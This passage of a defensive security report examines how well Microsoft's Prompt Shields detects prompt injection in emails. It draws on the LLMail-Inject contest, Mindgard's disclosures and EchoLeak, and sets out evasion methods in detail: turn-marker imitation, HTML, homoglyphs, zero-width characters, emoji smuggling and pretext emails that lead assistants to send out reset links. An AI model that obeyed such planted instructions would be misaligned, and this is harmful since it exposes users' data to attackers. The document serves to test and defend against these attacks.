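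A detection rate per email also overstates how well the classifier stops someone who keeps trying. Suppose Eve has written five emails that would each work on the model, and the classifier has a 67.8% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.678⁵, or about 86%. With the phase 2 rate of 48.7%, it is about 97%. Both chances would be lower if the emails were similar, because the classifier would then tend to catch or miss them together, but Eve can make them less alike by trying different pretexts.

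### What the other detectors look at

Unlike a text classifier, TaskTracker looks for a change in the model's task after the model reads the email. Even a politely worded request to forward messages might therefore stand out if Bob had asked only for a summary. TaskTracker needs access to a model's internal activity, which an application can get for an open model such as Phi-3-medium but normally not for one behind a commercial API. It could still run on a separate open model, but that model might react to the email differently from the assistant's model.

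An LLM judge needs no such access and no special training. The developer writes a prompt explaining what to look for, and can revise it when a new kind of attack appears, as Microsoft did for phase 2. A judge can also interpret unusual emails better than a small classifier can. But it is slower and more expensive to run, and because it reads the attacker's text, it may itself follow instructions in the email.

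Tsun-Han Chiang of the security company Trend Micro, who finished fourth, imitated the markers that separate conversation turns in a model's input. He found that these made the model more likely to obey, but that the judge would detect them. He then tried HTML, the language of web pages, because ordinary HTML uses many of the same symbols, which gave a plausible explanation for their presence in his emails.

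He also experimented with other languages, added random characters and removed pieces of text. These methods resemble character injection, but here the email also had to make the assistant act. He doesn't say how often each method succeeded, or whether those that helped against the judge also helped against Prompt Shields.

The second-placed team, also from Trend Micro, said its experience building prompt injection detectors gave it an early advantage. It later tailored its attacks to how each of the two models distributed its attention over the text. But Tran Huu Bach, who came third and solved 35 levels, said the contest didn't require extensive knowledge and that he approached it like a puzzle.

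### Getting past one defence or all of them

Most users of Prompt Shields care more about whether a determined attacker will eventually get through than about how many emails it catches. *LLMail-Inject* measures this with the team success rate, the share of teams that solved a level, presumably out of those that attempted it. In scenario 4, when Prompt Shields was the only defence, 60% of teams found an email that got past the classifier and made the assistant send out data from the mailbox.

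The rate fell to 0.166, or about one in six, when teams faced all the defences at once. Stacking defences helps if they miss different attacks. If three detectors each missed 40% of attacks independently, only 6.4% would pass all three (0.4³). If they all missed the same attacks, 40% would still pass, and the extra detectors would add only false alarms. Real detectors fall between these two cases, and an adaptive attacker looks for emails that they all miss.

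The defences also impose conflicting requirements on the attacker. For example, symbols that help to control the model may cause the judge to flag the email, and a polite request that gets past the judge may not get the model to do anything. An attacker facing all the defences has to solve every one of these problems in a single email, instead of only one.

Successful teams averaged 89 attempts before their first success against Prompt Shields, compared with 506 against the combination. The rules allowed each team one entry a minute, so at full speed that many attempts would take about an hour and a half for Prompt Shields and nearly eight and a half hours for the combination. Neither is much work for a criminal who could reuse a working email on many victims.

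The number of attempts varied widely around both averages, which also leave out every team that gave up. About five in six teams never beat the combination in scenario 4, so the average there mostly describes the strongest or most persistent attackers and is a poor guide to how long a typical team would need. Participants could also attempt the levels in any order, and some may have begun the combined levels with emails that had already worked elsewhere. For those teams, the count of 506 would understate the total effort.

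No defence in the contest guaranteed protection, but adding other kinds of defence cut the share of teams that succeeded from three in five to one in six. The better version of Prompt Shields alone caught only 6 or 7 percentage points more of the working attacks.

### Why an ordinary-looking email can pass

Some attacks used social engineering, which normally means deceiving a person with a believable pretext, such as an urgent request from a colleague. Here, the emails were meant to deceive the assistant. They looked like ordinary office emails and presented the attacker's request as a routine part of the work they described, without telling the model to ignore its instructions or claiming to be a system message.

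As with Zarfati's email-forwarding example, the same request could come from a colleague, and *LLMail-Inject* includes harmless emails that contain instructions. The organisers also checked for false positives on emails from Enron, an energy company whose staff mailboxes became public after it collapsed in 2001. Office mail is a demanding test because a classifier that flags every command would interrupt much of a company's correspondence, while one that allows ordinary commands will also allow an attack phrased like one.

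This limits what Microsoft can achieve by training on more examples. If the training data labels a polite request as an attack in one email and as harmless in another, the classifier has to find some other difference between them. There may be one, such as an unusually precise description of the message to send, but participants could remove such clues once they noticed the classifier reacted to them. The blocklist in phase 2 has a similar limit, because it recognises rewordings of known attacks, and a new pretext may not resemble any of them.

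An email with a believable pretext is also less likely to be altered or to arouse suspicion than one with altered characters. It contains no invisible characters for the application to strip out and no misspellings that might make Bob suspicious, so he might read the whole email and notice nothing wrong.

### The emails that pass are less likely to work

Making an attack email look more ordinary also makes the model more likely to summarise it rather than follow its instructions. In the contest, submissions that a defence detected triggered the email tool about 19% of the time, compared with about 4% for undetected ones. The features that make an instruction effective, such as a direct command or an imitation of the conversation format, also seem to make it easier to detect.

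This supports the objection that evasion rates like Mindgard's overstate the danger. The trade-off also means that the classifier's detection rates in the contest would probably be lower if they covered all submissions. They cover only emails that triggered the tool, which were easier to detect than the rest. Leaving out the other emails is reasonable, because an email that the model ignores does no harm.

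However, the comparison between 19% and 4% has several weaknesses. It combines different defences, including TaskTracker, which looks for signs that the model has taken on a new task. These signs should be more common when the model is about to obey the email, so TaskTracker could produce part of the gap even if the wording of the emails made no difference.

The undetected group also mixes different kinds of email. Microsoft marked every submission as undetected on levels that used only spotlighting, because spotlighting doesn't detect anything. Unless the organisers excluded those levels, the 4% figure covers both blatant attacks that no detector examined and emails that spotlighting made less effective, which would push it in opposite directions. Participants probably also sent harmless test messages to learn how the system responded, and these would pass the detectors and trigger nothing.

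Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions in phase 1, or fewer than about 3,700, succeeded from start to finish. That is the success rate per submission rather than a given attacker's chance of success, since the 224 teams that Microsoft counted in that phase averaged about 1,650 submissions each. At a success rate of only 0.5%, a team with that many submissions would have had about eight successes. Most of the failures were steps towards an email that worked, and participants faced no penalty for them.

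The success rate also depends on the two models, which are small and date from 2024. A newer model might ignore more of the emails, which would lower the success rate without any change to Prompt Shields. An assistant with more tools than the contest's single email command would give attackers more ways to cause harm.

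## What did Microsoft say and change, and does its reply cover documents?

Six months before LLMail-Inject opened in December 2024, Mindgard told Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles flaws in Microsoft products, that altered characters could get jailbreaks past Prompt Shields. Mindgard later published the dates of the disclosure. The last row of the table comes from Hackett and colleagues.

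| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February 2024 | Mindgard finds that spaces and special characters can change the verdicts of Azure's guardrails |
| 4 March 2024 | Mindgard reports the flaw in AI Text Moderation, Azure's hate speech filter |
| 7 March 2024 | Microsoft acknowledges that report |
| 6 June 2024 | Mindgard reports the flaw in Prompt Shields |
| 18 June 2024 | Mindgard closes the disclosure; Microsoft has rated the issue "moderate" and is working on fixes |
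| By October 2024 | Microsoft has deployed stronger mitigations, according to Mindgard |
| April 2025 | The researchers complete their final disclosures to the makers of the six guardrails |

More than three months passed between the discovery and the report on Prompt Shields. Microsoft then moved the product out of preview in August, before the earliest date Mindgard gives for the mitigations.

The "moderate" rating may not apply to Prompt Shields. Mindgard mentions a single rating for "the issue", only 12 days after it reported the Prompt Shields flaw. Its disclosure notice of the same day, *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2024), describes only the text moderation flaw from March.

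### Did the October 2024 changes work?

SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft’s Azure AI system filters* (2024) published Mindgard's announcement on 29 October. It says that outright fixes or better detection had made the techniques less effective, but it gives no detection rate from after the changes. Knowles (2024), in *Mindgard reveals vulnerabilities in Azure AI content safety*, attributes the claim of improvement to Microsoft and also gives figures only from before the changes.

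The announcement in SecurityInfoWatch, the source of the earlier figures, may have swapped the results for Prompt Shields and text moderation. It reported that character injection cut Prompt Shields' detection rate from 89% to 7%, and text moderation's from 90% to 19.37%. But Mindgard's own post implies 19.37% for Prompt Shields under the least effective of the four successful techniques (89.03% reduced by 78.24%). For text moderation, subtracting the post's smallest reduction, 83.05 points, from 90% gives 6.95%, or about 7%. The announcement and the post agree that spaces between letters got past Prompt Shields every time.

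According to the announcement, the fixes would arrive in "model updates", so Microsoft probably retrained the classifier. It may also have cleaned up the text before classifying it.

The later study by Hackett and colleagues could show whether the changes worked only if the researchers tested Prompt Shields after October 2024. They don't date their tests, and the evidence on timing is mixed. Some of the work must be later, because it included Vijil's detector, which is built on ModernBERT, a model from December 2024. The study also used GPT-4o-mini behind the guardrails instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it isn't just the early 2024 test republished.

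On the other hand, the researchers cite Azure documentation that they accessed on 6 August 2024, and Mindgard was planning to publish a more detailed paper that December. The researchers may have tested Prompt Shields before the changes and added Vijil's detector afterwards. They also give 4 April 2025 as the access date for their jailbreak collection, but they give the same date for an unrelated software page, so they may only have been checking their references that day.

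If the Azure tests came after Microsoft's changes, at least one of the reported techniques still worked. Replacing letters with digits evaded the five guardrails tested on jailbreaks in 369 of 390 attempts (94.62%). Even if Prompt Shields made all 21 catches, it missed 57 of its 78 prompts (73%). It therefore caught at most 27% of jailbreaks altered this way, compared with at most about 19% in early 2024, so it can have improved only slightly. The average evasion rates for accents and homoglyphs are too low for the same calculation, and Microsoft may have had more success against those techniques.

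In July 2025 Microsoft said that it fixes the specific flaws reported to it and also looks for variants. Replacing letters with digits would be an exception, since it was one of the five techniques in Mindgard's original test. But if Hackett and colleagues ran their Azure tests before October, their study contains no evidence about the fixes. They could resolve this by publishing the dates of those tests.

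### The exchange in CSO

Microsoft replied publicly in autumn 2024 through CSO, a trade publication for security managers. According to CSO's *Security researchers circumvent Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety*, the company thanked Mindgard and said it had strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts. It also said the techniques stayed within the user's individual session and posed no security risk to other users. It added that they affected a small number of prompts, which people wouldn't encounter "when using the service as intended", and that its systems had layers of protection besides Prompt Shields.

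Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's chief executive and a professor at Lancaster University, answered that Microsoft's Security Response Center had classified the findings as vulnerabilities. He argued that if the techniques can evade the guardrail, attackers can use them to cause harm. He also said the techniques were repeatable, and that even if they affected only a few prompts, the service was "not functioning as intended or stated".

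Garraghan's point about repeatability is a good answer to Microsoft's phrase "small number of prompts". Anyone can put spaces between the letters of any prompt, and in Mindgard's test this worked every time. Microsoft may have meant that Mindgard tested only a few prompts, or that few customers send such text. In either case, an attacker could still alter another prompt.

His last point is harder to accept as he put it. Microsoft had said that Prompt Shields could "effectively identify" attacks, without giving a detection rate, so a few misses wouldn't contradict that claim. But Prompt Shields missed at least four-fifths of the jailbreaks under each of four simple alterations, which is much harder to reconcile with "effectively".

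Mindgard also claimed more than its evidence supports when it listed consequences such as exposed confidential information and unauthorised access to internal systems. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) recognises this kind of evasion, which it calls "input perturbation", as a possible vulnerability. To qualify, the altered inputs must consistently produce wrong outputs and have a demonstrable security impact. Mindgard demonstrated the wrong verdicts, but its figures don't show how the model then responded.

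Azure also turns on text moderation automatically, but character injection worked against that filter as well as Prompt Shields. A hateful prompt with altered letters could therefore pass both filters, though the model's safety training might still stop it.

### When the session belongs to the victim

The session argument is reasonable for the attack Mindgard tested, because someone who types a jailbreak normally gets the result in their own chat. Microsoft has applied this reasoning since 2023, when it said that a manipulated response shown only to the attacker was not an in-scope vulnerability. Its Copilot bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, typically gives no award for such cases either.

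Even with jailbreaks, the argument depends on the application. If a chatbot publishes its answers on a public page or updates a record that other customers rely on, the effect extends beyond the session. Under its rules, Microsoft rates manipulated responses as more severe when other users see them or when they affect decisions about those users. An offensive answer can also harm the company that runs the chatbot.

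In a document attack, the session belongs to the victim. Bob's session gives the assistant access to the password-reset link that Eve wants, so an attack limited to that session can still harm him. Eve doesn't need access to the assistant, and she can send the same email to thousands of people. Bob can also encounter the attack while using the service as intended, since all he did was ask for a summary of his email.

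Microsoft makes the same distinction in its severity ratings. The table shows how Microsoft rated prompt injection in November 2024.

| What the attack achieves | Typical case | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| It only influences the model's output | A jailbreak in the attacker's own session | Content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |
| It takes another user's data, or acts for that user with their privileges, after a click or other interaction | A document attack that produces a link for the victim to click | Important |
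| It does the same without any interaction | A document attack that sends the data out by itself | Critical |

None of these ratings is "moderate". Microsoft reserves the right to rate cases the table doesn't cover, and the table may have been different in June. Still, giving the flaw any severity level lends some support to Garraghan's claim that Microsoft treated it as a security vulnerability.

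The ratings apply to complete attacks, so a missed detection in an email wouldn't be Critical on its own.

The 2024 dispute between Mindgard and Microsoft wasn't about documents, however. Mindgard had tested Prompt Shields only with jailbreaks, although the document check was already ten weeks old when Mindgard filed its report in June. Microsoft answered that report, and Garraghan's reply in CSO didn't mention emails or web pages either. Microsoft's answer therefore doesn't offer reassurance about document attacks, but Mindgard's test doesn't show how well altered characters work on the document check. The two checks may share the weakness, since both have to read text that an attacker has written. LLMail-Inject, which did test emails, began after the October changes, and many teams still got past the classifier.

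Microsoft's point about other layers applies better to documents, at least in its own products. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a model could leak data through an image URL, Microsoft blocked that route outright, so the protection doesn't depend on a classifier detecting the attack. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Developers who buy Prompt Shields don't get these protections with it. In Zarfati's example, the assistant can open Eve's web page without asking Bob, and text moderation wouldn't help because her email contains nothing hateful or violent.

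### EchoLeak and the classifier in Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a document attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, discovered it in January 2025, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it and reported no known exploitation against customers. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that the attack email easily passed Microsoft's XPIA classifiers because its instructions read as if they were meant for the person receiving it. Aim sells its own guardrails, but the explanation fits the results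 of LLMail-Inject, where ordinary-looking office emails also got through.

Ravia doesn't say that the classifier was Prompt Shields. Microsoft's security documentation for Copilot doesn't name it either. The documentation mentions XPIA classifiers and refers to Azure AI Content Safety only in connection with harmful content. The two may still be linked, because in July 2025 Microsoft listed Prompt Shields among the techniques it uses internally, and Copilot's security logs, as Microsoft describes them, have separate flags for attacks in user prompts and attacks in files, much like the two checks in Prompt Shields. A Microsoft notice says that its Purview compliance software uses Prompt Shields to look for risky AI interactions, but Purview is a monitoring tool, not the filter inside Copilot. Copilot and Prompt Shields may share a model, but EchoLeak is direct evidence only about the classifier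 in Copilot.

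## How should a developer test it and limit what a miss can do?

A hostile email can reach the model because Prompt Shields misclassified it or because the application never submitted it as a document. Developers can't retrain the classifier, but they can fix their own configuration, so they should rule out configuration errors before counting misses. When an expected attack seems to go undetected, Microsoft tells them to check whether the guardrail is assigned to the right deployment or agent, whether it scans the place where the attack arrives, and whether it detected the attack without blocking it.

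### Errors that look like misses

If an application pastes a document into the user's message without tags, Prompt Shields checks it only for user prompt attacks. An obvious test attack may not reveal this mistake, because the user prompt check might catch it too. For example, TrueFoundry illustrates a blocked document attack with a line inside the user's message that openly orders the model to ignore its instructions.

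The application's logs show more clearly whether it sent documents in the right field. In the examples from Mozilla.ai's *Azure Prompt Shields Guardrail Usage*, a request without documents returns `None` in place of the document verdicts, while a request with two documents returns a verdict for each. If Bob asks for a summary of two emails and the log contains `None`, the application put the emails in the wrong field. In Foundry, developers can fix this by tagging the documents. However, Microsoft's guide to the tags applies only to the classic version of the portal, so developers on the new version should confirm that tagged emails get a document verdict.

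Other errors leave text with no check at all. An agent's guardrail may cover the user's request but not the tool response that contains Eve's email. Gateways can have similar gaps. The sample configuration for another gateway, in LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, runs text moderation on every request but Prompt Shields only on requests that name it. In "annotate" mode, the assistant may follow Eve's instructions even after Prompt Shields correctly detects them, unless the developer has written code that acts on the detection.

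Prompt Shields returns an error for texts over 10,000 characters. If a developer shortens a document to avoid the error but then sends the full version to the model, everything after the cut goes unchecked. Checking the document in chunks avoids this, but a split can cut an instruction in half. TrueFoundry makes chunks of at most 9,500 characters, preferably ending at a paragraph break, but they never overlap, so a long instruction can still be split.

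Developers who write their own splitting code could repeat the last 500 characters of each chunk at the start of the next. Any instruction of up to 500 characters would then appear whole in at least one chunk. Scanning a 200,000-character report this way takes 23 calls instead of 22. Either way, the scan costs about 8 cents at the sample price in LiteLLM's documentation ($0.38 per 1,000 records of up to 1,000 characters each).

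### Cleaning text before the scan

An application can undo many character tricks before it sends text to Prompt Shields. The usual first step is Unicode normalisation, which replaces different encodings of the same character with a single one. The NFC form merges only exact equivalents, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent. NFKC also replaces stylistic variants, so a full-width "Ｈ" becomes an ordinary "H".

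Neither form changes a Russian "о" into a Latin "o", because Unicode treats them as different letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated text, therefore uses a separate table of look-alikes. Its later steps strip accents, delete all of Unicode's "format" characters (including zero-width spaces) and collapse repeated spaces.

The table matches such steps to the twelve techniques that Hackett and colleagues tested.

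| Technique | Cleaning step | What the step leaves or damages |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | NFKC | It also turns 10⁵ into 105 |
| Accents, underline marks | Separate the marks from the letters and delete them | Japanese が (ga) becomes か (ka) |
| Homoglyphs | Map look-alikes to Latin letters | It garbles real Russian and Greek |
| Zero-width spaces, Unicode tags | Delete format characters | It misspells some Persian words and splits some emoji |
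| Emoji smuggling | Delete variation selectors | Some emoji look different |
| Bidirectional text | Delete the direction controls | The letters may stay in reverse order |
| Upside-down text | Map the turned letters back and reverse the order | Letters from phonetic alphabets change |
| Digits for letters | Map digits to letters | It ruins dates, prices and phone numbers |
| Spaces between letters | Join single letters | Word boundaries may be lost |
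| Deleted letters | None that is reliable | The text stays damaged |

Emoji smuggling needs its own rule because it uses variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks, not format characters. A filter that deletes only format characters would miss this technique, which got past Prompt Shields every time. Encoded text also needs separate handling. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, caught homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters but missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding because it didn't decode them first.

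Normalization can seriously damage legitimate text. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on text collections for language research, explains that NFKC counts as "destructive" because it can change the meaning of a character, such as a subscript digit. The paper still recommends NFKC, with the original text kept as metadata. Stripping accents is harder to justify in an application whose users write French or Japanese.

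One compromise for look-alike letters is to act only on words that mix alphabets, which *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) recommends flagging. This leaves ordinary Russian words intact, but it misses English words spelled entirely in Russian letters, such as "сору" for "copy". Full-width letters don't trigger a mixed-alphabet check either, according to *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), so the application still needs NFKC normalization.

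### Sending the model what the classifier saw

The application has to send the cleaned text to both the classifier and the model. If only the classifier receives it, Eve's hidden characters still reach the model unchecked, which recreates the gap that emoji smuggling exploits. The application also has to clean the text before the JSON escaping that Foundry needs for tagged documents. Escaping can turn a zero-width space into the six visible characters `\u200B`, which a filter for invisible characters would ignore.

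Cleaning can make detection worse, though. In Mindgard's 2024 test, zero-width spaces made jailbreaks easier for Prompt Shields to catch, so removing the spaces would have let some jailbreaks through. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned text and logging what the cleaning removed. The scanner in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) checks its rules against four versions of each input.

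An application could likewise send both versions to Prompt Shields, block the document if either gets an "attack" verdict, and otherwise pass only the cleaned one to the model. It could also scan a third copy with digits mapped to letters, without passing that copy on, so that the model still gets the correct dates and prices. Each extra scan adds to the cost and to the chance of a false alarm.

### How much cleaning helps

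In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested models that answer questions from web pages, using 6,200 pages they built in the style of social media, some with hidden instructions. When the only defence was a prompt telling the models to ignore instructions in the pages, the models obeyed instructions hidden with zero-width characters 23.2% of the time. Applying NFKC normalisation and removing control characters cut this to 7.8% and added about 5 milliseconds to a typical one-second response.

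The same cleaning had almost no effect on instructions hidden in invisible parts of a web page's code, which worked 34.0% of the time before and 33.1% after. Removing the invisible parts cut that to 12.3%, but had no real effect on attacks that used zero-width characters. An application needs both steps, and it has to remove the invisible parts before it extracts the text, because extraction makes them look the same as visible text.

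The best figures for classifiers come from *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), which tested cleaning on English texts with nine detectors of AI-generated writing. Cleaning exactly restored 97% of texts with zero-width characters, and every detector returned to its normal performance. For texts containing homoglyphs, cleaning with a table of 47 look-alikes brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its normal level.

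Unicode's list of look-alike characters is far longer than the short table, but it did no better on detection. It also rewrote 15% of unaltered texts, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised false alarms for four of the nine detectors. Cleaning couldn't undo synonym changes. Neither study included Prompt Shields, so its users have to measure the benefit themselves.

### A test with the application's own documents

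The false alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of text, so a local test should start with harmless documents from the application. For Bob's assistant, this means several thousand real emails, including requests from managers, newsletters, and mail in every language the staff use.

The developer should send the attacks as emails to a test mailbox, since Eve's would also arrive by email. Microsoft's *Quickstart*, its introduction to the API, includes a sample email that is enough to check that the connection works, but it is an easy case because it openly addresses "John's digital assistant". The developer should also test with the LLMail-Inject emails, which are harder, and add some that ask for actions this particular assistant can take.

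A developer should send each attack through unaltered and then in altered versions, so that both results cover the same emails, and should alter the harmless emails in the same ways. Shill and Nandi set their AI-text detectors to flag 1% of ordinary human texts. After they inserted zero-width characters, some of the detectors flagged 98% to 100% of those texts. If they had altered only the AI-generated texts, the detectors would have appeared to improve.

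For every attack, the developer should record whether Prompt Shields flagged it and whether the assistant obeyed it. This means letting flagged emails through during the test, with a fake reset link in the mailbox and the developer's own server in place of Eve's. The results for 300 attacks might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Assistant obeyed | Assistant didn't obey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
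| Flagged | 42 | 168 | 210 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 51 | 249 | 300 |

The detection rate is 70%, but only 9 attacks (3%) succeed end to end. Without Prompt Shields, 51 (17%) would have succeeded. Measuring both detection and end-to-end success is useful because a change of model could raise the success rate above 3% while the detection rate stayed at 70%.

### What 300 trials can show

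Suppose Prompt Shields flags all 300 attacks. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so at 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. For n attacks, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

The same formula applies to false alarms. To confirm a rate below 0.006%, the level at which half the alerts in the earlier example were real, a developer would need to test about 50,000 harmless emails without a false alarm.

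Altered copies don't count as independent trials. If a developer tests 12 versions of each of 25 emails, that makes 300 tests, but versions of the same email may tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 25 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 11%. The results also go out of date as Microsoft updates the classifier, so the developer should date each test and repeat it regularly.

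These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test set, and Eve can keep revising her email until it works. Even if she drew emails at random from the developer's collection, a 1% miss rate would give her a 95% chance of at least one miss in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If she learns from each failure, she will probably need fewer attempts. A developer who adjusts the cleaning steps until the test set passes fits them to those attacks, so the next result on that set will look better than it should.

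Guo and Wei also ran a fixed set of attacks and an adaptive set on 2,350 real web pages. The adaptive set raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without added defences, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all of them. The study did not cover attackers who knew the system's full prompt, and they might do better. To get closer to that case, a developer can give a colleague who knows the defences a fixed number of attempts, show them the verdict after each, and record how many they need to succeed.

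### After a miss

Microsoft designs its own systems so that injections that get through don't harm customers. It compares this with software security, where protections in compilers and operating systems stop attackers from exploiting memory bugs that programmers failed to remove. Microsoft also tells Prompt Shields customers to always add further layers of validation. Another detector or spotlighting can make an attack less likely to succeed, but limits on what the assistant can do still work when every detector misses the attack.

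To take over Bob's account, Eve needs the assistant to find the password-reset message and send the link to her server. Permissions can prevent the first step. If the assistant can read only the thread that Bob asked about, it can't find the reset message, whatever instructions Eve's email contains. But Bob then can't ask questions about the rest of his mailbox.

Microsoft 365 Copilot offers finer control. Companies can label files by sensitivity and stop Copilot from summarising some of them. This keeps more of the search useful, but someone has to apply the labels, and a reset message that arrived from an outside website five minutes ago probably wouldn't have one.

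The application can prevent the second step by refusing to open any address that isn't on a list of approved sites. The request to Eve's server then fails even if the assistant has already copied the link. However, Bob can no longer use the assistant to read pages on other sites, and someone has to maintain the list. The block must also cover images and clickable links in the assistant's answers, because an attacker can put data in their addresses. An approved site is still a risk if the assistant can post there and Eve can read the result, as with a public code repository.

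The application could also ask Bob for approval before it opens a page. This stops the attack only if he notices something wrong. He can check the recipient and wording of a draft email, but a web address containing an encoded reset link looks much like any other long address. The requests also interrupt him, and if there are many, he may start approving them without reading them. Microsoft acknowledges that asking for approval worsens the user experience, and relies on it where it can't sufficiently detect or limit the harm in other ways.

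An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need to open web pages. Removing that tool and showing the answers as plain text, without images or clickable links, would close the route to Eve's server, and Bob would lose little. Her email could still make the summary misleading, and restricting permissions, blocking addresses or requiring approval wouldn't prevent that.
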